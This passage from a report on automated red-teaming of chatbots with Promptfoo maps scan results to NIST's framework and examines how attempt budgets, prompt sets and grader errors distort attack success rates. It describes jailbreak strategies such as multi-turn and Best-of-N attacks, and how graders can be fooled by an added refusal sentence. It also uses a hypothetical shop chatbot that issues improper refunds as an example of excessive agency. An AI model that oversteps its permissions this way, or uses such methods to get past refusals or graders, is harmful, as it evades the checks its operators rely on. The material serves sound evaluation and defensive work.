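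| 2.6 | Evaluation for potential misuse and abuse | Regular evaluation for safety risks, and proof that the system is safe and can fail safely | Chemical, biological and other weapons, unsafe practices |
| 2.8 | Privacy and data protection | Risks to do with transparency and accountability | `bfla`, `bola`, `rbac` |
| 2.9 | Assessment of "risk values" | An explained, validated and documented model, with its output interpreted in context | Excessive agency |
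| 2.13 | Effectiveness of transparency methods | Effectiveness of the organisation's own testing metrics and processes | Excessive agency |

Promptfoo's version of 2.4 is close to the start of NIST's 2.6, so a company that files its results by Promptfoo's numbers would put its safety tests in the wrong place. It would also have nothing to file under NIST's 2.4, which covers monitoring in production and so requires observing real users. Similarly, access-control tests are useful evidence about privacy, but NIST's 2.8 covers transparency and accountability.

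Item 2.13 concerns whether the tests themselves work. NVISO's finding that the grader had missed one of two successful attacks is relevant evidence, but another run of the `excessive-agency` plugin would not be.

Even where the wording matches, the tests may not cover what it describes. Both versions of 2.11 concern fairness and bias, and Promptfoo maps it to plugins for harassment, hate speech and insults. A bank's chatbot that politely steered customers from one ethnic group towards more expensive loans could pass all three.

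Several other items are about documentation. Under 2.1, an organisation should document the test sets, metrics and tools it used. Promptfoo maps this to five privacy plugins, whose results don't show whether anyone kept records. The scan's saved configuration and test cases would be good evidence for 2.1, even if the chatbot failed every test. NIST's *Measure*, part of the companion Playbook, explains that such records make tests repeatable and consistent.

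Promptfoo's guide omits item 1.3, which recommends that independent assessors, or people other than the system's front-line developers, take part in regular assessments. The Playbook suggests using separate testing teams and checking whether they have enough independence and resources. No plugin could test for this, but an organisation that worked only from Promptfoo's list wouldn't know that NIST recommends it. Promptfoo also shortens item 1.1, leaving out NIST's advice to document risks the organisation will not or cannot measure.

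Promptfoo lists plugins for 20 of NIST's 22 items, but only 19 different plugins in total. The `excessive-agency` plugin appears under 13 items and is the only plugin for four of them. A single unauthorised action by the shop's chatbot could therefore look like a failure on more than half of the Measure function's items.

Promptfoo acknowledges that environmental impact (2.12), feedback from stakeholders (3.3) and business value (its version of 4.3) need more than automated tests, and that red teaming should be part of a wider programme with governance and documentation. Yet it supplies plugins for 3.3 and 4.3, and claims that the full preset tests a system against "all NIST AI RMF measurement criteria". The limits it acknowledges are much closer to the truth than this claim, though it should list more of them.

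### NIST's revision and its change of vocabulary

NIST's numbers may also change soon. In July 2026 the official text was still version 1.0, with a notice that it was being revised, and NIST planned to update the Playbook afterwards. In August NIST asked for comments on a draft about testing methods, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). NIST noted in the announcement that evaluation methods can vary significantly between fields and that many parts of an evaluation are specific to one application. A preset starts with the same plugins for a shop and a hospital, so each would have to add its own tests.

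US agencies have also begun to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI. NIST has retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), though on 30 September 2026 the page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. On 9 November NIST (2026) announced a draft "SI Report" that classifies attacks on machine-learning systems, with a focus on agents. Despite its name, the report covers the sort of system that Promptfoo tests, so a search for current guidance needs to include both terms.

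### The case for using the labels anyway

In *OWASP Red Teaming*, Vanessa Sauter makes Promptfoo's case for a shared vocabulary. She argues that OWASP is a recognised standard whose lists give security leaders risks they can cite and explain to colleagues. Promptfoo similarly argues that ATLAS gives the people who attack a system in tests and those who defend it a common language. The consultancy Thoughtworks, which doesn't sell Promptfoo, largely agrees. Its *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) warns that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise".

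This is a good argument for labeling failures. If the shop's developers learn that an improper refund is a case of excessive agency, they can look up OWASP's advice and find that they should limit what the chatbot can do. The argument is weaker for passes, since a column of passed headings can easily become another checkbox exercise. Sauter also calls OWASP's guidance "just one part of a comprehensive security strategy". A shop that shares its results should give the framework edition and plugin names next to each heading, so that readers can judge how well the plugins match the heading.

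## What a scan's results can and cannot show

The shop learns much more from a failed test than from a passed one. If a scan gets the chatbot to issue an improper refund, and the payment records confirm it, the weakness exists no matter how many other tests the chatbot passed. A scan without failures shows only that the attacks it tried don't work very often.

### How much a clean scan rules out

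If an attack has the same chance of success, p, on every try and the tries are independent, the chance that 100 tries all fail is (1 − p)^100. That chance is just under 5 per cent when p is 3 per cent, and lower when p is higher, so 100 failed tries put a 95 per cent upper limit of about 3 per cent on the attack's success rate.

At a success rate of 3 per cent, an attacker who also makes 100 independent attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97^100). Smaller scans rule out even less. With Promptfoo's default of five tests per plugin, a clean result is compatible with a success rate of up to 45 per cent. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1 per cent for a single weakness would take about 3,000 clean probes, almost a third of the free monthly allowance.

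The same thing happens with real models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model. None succeeded on a single attempt, but when they sent each one 100 times, a grader with written criteria counted 25 of the 50 as successes. They hadn't checked the grader against human labels, so the exact number is uncertain, but a test that sent each request only once would have missed these successes.

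In practice, tries are rarely independent. Attackers learn from refusals, so later tries may be better than earlier ones. A scan's prompts also resemble each other, since one model writes them all from one description, and 100 similar prompts rule out less than 100 varied prompts would. Some goals are also much easier than others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran the same automated attack three times against an undefended model, and the attack tended to succeed on the same goals each time. The average correlation between runs was 0.62, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The 3 per cent limit is therefore probably too optimistic, and it applies only to attacks like the ones in the scan.

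### What an attack success rate depends on

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks judged to have succeeded. The name is slightly misleading because most researchers count goals, not individual attempts. If an attacker asks for a phishing email 50 times and gets it once, researchers usually count that as one success out of one goal.

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2025 NeurIPS position paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, argues that comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) often can't support the conclusions people draw from them. Promptfoo's co-founder Michael D'Angelo accepted this argument in Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* (December 2025). He warned that a rate depends on the attempt budget, the prompt set and the grader, which can shift it by 50 percentage points or more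 while the attack stays the same.

**Attempt budget.** Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2. One attack, which varies the model's sampling settings, scored 89 per cent. The other, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, scored 31 per cent. But the first attack got 392 replies to each prompt and the second got only one. With K independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

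1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time would therefore score about 10 per cent with 10 tries, 39 per cent with 50 and 98 per cent with 392.

The formula can also mislead if goals differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks always succeed on one goal in 100 and never succeed on the other 99. The average success rate is 1 per cent, even after 392 tries at each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. Making sampling more random mostly left the success rate of a single try at around 20 per cent, but greatly raised the chance that at least one of 49 tries would work. This happened because more prompts had a small chance of success.

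Repeating unaltered questions can work about as well as a clever attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 160 such questions, 50 times each with sampling set to be very random, and reported an attack success rate of 83 per cent. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same questions reached 88 per cent, though that study used a different grader.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which cites D'Angelo's post, compared 11 attacks by giving each the same number of calls to the target. The ranking depended on the number of calls. On a small Llama model, an attack that searches a tree of prompts had a success rate of 60.5 per cent after 5 calls, compared with 43.5 per cent for Best-of-N, which sends randomly altered copies of one prompt. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0 to 91.5 per cent. The study covers only single-turn attacks, so it can't rank Crescendo or Hydra.

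Promptfoo's users face the same problem within a single report. `jailbreak:meta` gets up to ten tries at each goal, while Base64 gets one. If `jailbreak:meta` finds more failures in the shop's chatbot, the shop can't tell whether it is a better attack or just had more tries. D'Angelo suggests running one scan without strategies and another with a stated number of tries, such as Best-of-N with 25, and reporting both rates.

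**Prompt set.** A high attack success rate (ASR) means little if the model was right to answer the questions. The 160 questions came from a study by Chu and colleagues, who reported a success rate of over 80 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for "political activities", which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions in that category against the policy and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. One of the acceptable questions asked for policy proposals that a candidate could use in a campaign.

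A scan can count harmless replies as failures. If a plugin asks a shop's chatbot to explain the refund rules and the grader fails the explanation, the failure rate rises even though the chatbot did nothing wrong. The shop can check for this by reading the failures from inputs that no strategy has changed. If many of them are reasonable replies to reasonable questions, the shop should fix the test prompts or the grading criteria first.

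**Grader.** A grader can miss successful attacks and can also count unsuccessful ones as successes. The measured rate is

ASR = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of unsuccessful attacks wrongly counted × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that are equally vulnerable, with a true rate of 50 per cent. The grader is 80 per cent accurate on both, but it makes different mistakes on each:

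| System | Real successes caught | Unsuccessful attacks wrongly counted | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

System A looks safer only because of the grader. The numbers are invented, but real graders also make different mistakes on different models. In one study, graders often mistook safe replies from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones, which rarely happened with other models.

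### How reliable graders are

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four graders on 596 replies, each already labelled by three people. One grader was a classifier trained for this task, and the others were small chat models with a short instruction to answer yes or no. The last column of the table, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the ASR each grader would give for the same replies.

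| Grader | Harmful replies caught | "Harmful" verdicts that were correct | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

Gao then added harmless text to replies that the graders had correctly called harmful. At least one addition changed the verdict in 57 to 100 per cent of cases for the chat models, but in only 3 per cent for the classifier. A single sentence of refusal at the start was often enough. A chatbot that says it can't issue late refunds and then issues one might therefore get past a chat model grader. However, an attacker with access to the classifier's internal weights could reverse 21 of 30 confident verdicts by adding a short string of characters.

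These error rates probably don't apply to Promptfoo's default grader, which is GPT-5 according to Promptfoo's *About the Grader*. GPT-5 is far more capable than any model Gao tested, and Promptfoo gives it much more detailed criteria. Gao also didn't tune the instructions, which may explain some of the missed replies. The results matter more to users who grade with a small model on their own computer. Promptfoo tells them that grading "works well locally", but two of Gao's three chat models missed more than four-fifths of the harmful replies. These users should check their grader against replies they have labelled themselves.

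Written criteria still have a big advantage over simpler grading methods. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and graded the replies in several ways. Counting every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success gave an attack success rate of 96.0 per cent, while a model grading against written criteria gave 2.7 per cent. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

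Graders can also give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five models and counted an attack as successful only if the grader called the reply harmful ten times in a row. This lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they switched off the grader's randomness, so the instability came from the grading, not the attacks. Their rule is strict, since a reply that the grader calls harmful 90 per cent of the time would pass only about a third of the time. The test also used only ten prompts. The grader is not always the main source of variation. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, repeated grading of the same replies gave a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.62 between repeated attacks.

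Grading errors carry over into Promptfoo's risk scores. In Promptfoo's example, a hiring assistant shows bias in 5 of 10 attempts and scores 5.65 out of 10. If the grader had detected only two of the five, the same formula would give 4.84, and a team that blocks releases scoring above 5 would have released the assistant.

Promptfoo uses "false positive" both for safe replies marked as failures and for unsafe replies marked as passes, so the second, more dangerous mistake is easy to overlook. Developers usually notice a false alarm because they read the failures, but nobody may read a wrongly passed reply. A team that can't read everything should at least read a random sample of the passes, especially for actions such as refunds.

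### Promptfoo's own success rates

The "ASR Increase" column in Promptfoo's table of strategies lists 20–30% for Base64, 60–80% for the basic `jailbreak` strategy and 70–90% for `jailbreak:meta`, Crescendo and Hydra. These ranges are hard to use when judged by D'Angelo's own questions. An older copy of the table's data file, DagsHub's *strategies.ts*, contains them as fixed text, with no target, grader or attempt budget.

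In its advice on configuring scans, Promptfoo writes that multi-turn attacks "routinely add 70–90% more successful attacks", but it is unclear whether this means a relative increase or percentage points. A relative increase of that size would turn 10 successes into 17 to 19. When D'Angelo tested GPT-5.2 on the day of its release in December 2025, the success rate rose from 4.3 per cent without a strategy to 78.5 per cent with multi-turn attacks. That is 18 times as many successes, or a gain of 74 percentage points, so the result fits Promptfoo's range only if the range is in points. Single-turn attacks reached 61.0 per cent, a gain of 57 points. Some of both gains probably came from extra tries.

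In NVISO's small test, the iterative strategy added about 13 points, far below the 60–80 in the table. That test concerned access control, while D'Angelo tested for jailbreaks and harmful content. The shop's chatbot resembles NVISO's application more than it does a bare model, so the shop shouldn't expect increases as large as those in the table.

The 50–70% success rate listed for Retry is also hard to interpret, because Retry starts with attacks that are already known to work. One would expect a high rate even if it added nothing to them. The ranges may still be a rough guide to which strategies to try first, but they don't predict how many failures a scan will find.

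### What automated testing does well, and what it misses

Automated testing is still useful. Scans are fast, cheap and easy to repeat, and they can test more at every release than a human team could. D'Angelo's test of GPT-5.2 produced its first critical finding five minutes after the team began adding support for the model.

Automated attacks may also be more effective than manual ones. D'Angelo cites a study by Mulla and colleagues in which they succeeded more often, although the two kinds also took different amounts of time. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), human testers often miss strange-looking inputs that automated methods discover. But people devised multi-turn attacks and the technique of putting a harmful question in the past tense, which automated methods don't readily find on their own. Promptfoo can include such attacks once someone has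 thought of them.

Generic plugins are not tailored to a particular business. Suppose the shop sells three shirts for the price of two, and its chatbot will refund each shirt at full price. A customer could return all three and make a profit. A general test for excessive agency is unlikely to cover this, but an employee who handles returns might think of it immediately. Promptfoo warns that a poorly configured scan will miss vulnerabilities, and it recommends that users always add their own prompts and policies. The shop can turn the employee's idea into a custom policy, which the scan will then test at every release.

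A scan's settings also limit what it finds. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) points out that most jailbreaks have many adjustable settings, such as the number of conversation turns, and that success varies substantially with them. It proposes reporting how much of what an attack can achieve is missed by testing only one configuration. By this standard, a scan that finds no failures using Crescendo with five turns is little evidence that the application would withstand Crescendo with twenty.

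Real attackers may also use better methods than the scan does. ReCode, a new attack by He and colleagues, combines rewording, random changes to the text and a disguise as computer code. With a small open model as the attacker, it beat GPT-5 on 85 per cent of 100 harmful requests within 20 calls each. The best existing attack they tried reached 50 per cent. Large developers also have private tools, such as OpenAI's attacker model GPT-Red, which was still unreleased in July 2026. A scan with public methods can't show how an application would do against these.

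The same cautions apply to choosing a scanner. Promptfoo's best-known open-source alternatives include Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. A fair comparison would run all of them against the same application, with the same goals and number of calls, and use the same grader to score all the saved replies. Counts of attack types and success rates from vendors' own tests are poor substitutes for such a comparison.

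### Testing with a tool that a model developer owns

OpenAI owns Promptfoo, so it has an interest in how its own models and its competitors' models score. A company could build an agent on OpenAI's platform with an OpenAI model, attack it with OpenAI's scanner, and have GPT-5 grade the replies. Such a test would fall far short of the independent assessment that NIST recommends.

The most plausible problem is unintended bias in the grader. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to favour their own output when grading. GPT-5 might therefore grade an application built on GPT-5 more leniently than one built on Claude. This risk comes from using one developer's model as the default grader and would exist whoever owned Promptfoo, but the sale gives OpenAI less reason to change the default.

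Because the code is open, outsiders would have a good chance of noticing if a release quietly weakened a test. But in the free edition, most plugins and both recommended strategies rely on Promptfoo's servers, and a change there might not appear in the public code.

When a scan reports a failure, anyone can read the attack and the reply and check what the application did, so it matters little who owns Promptfoo. Ownership matters more for clean scans and for comparisons between OpenAI's models and other companies' models, because the reader has to trust the attacks and the grader. A company that depends on such a result can have another developer's model grade the saved replies, then read the replies where the two graders disagree.
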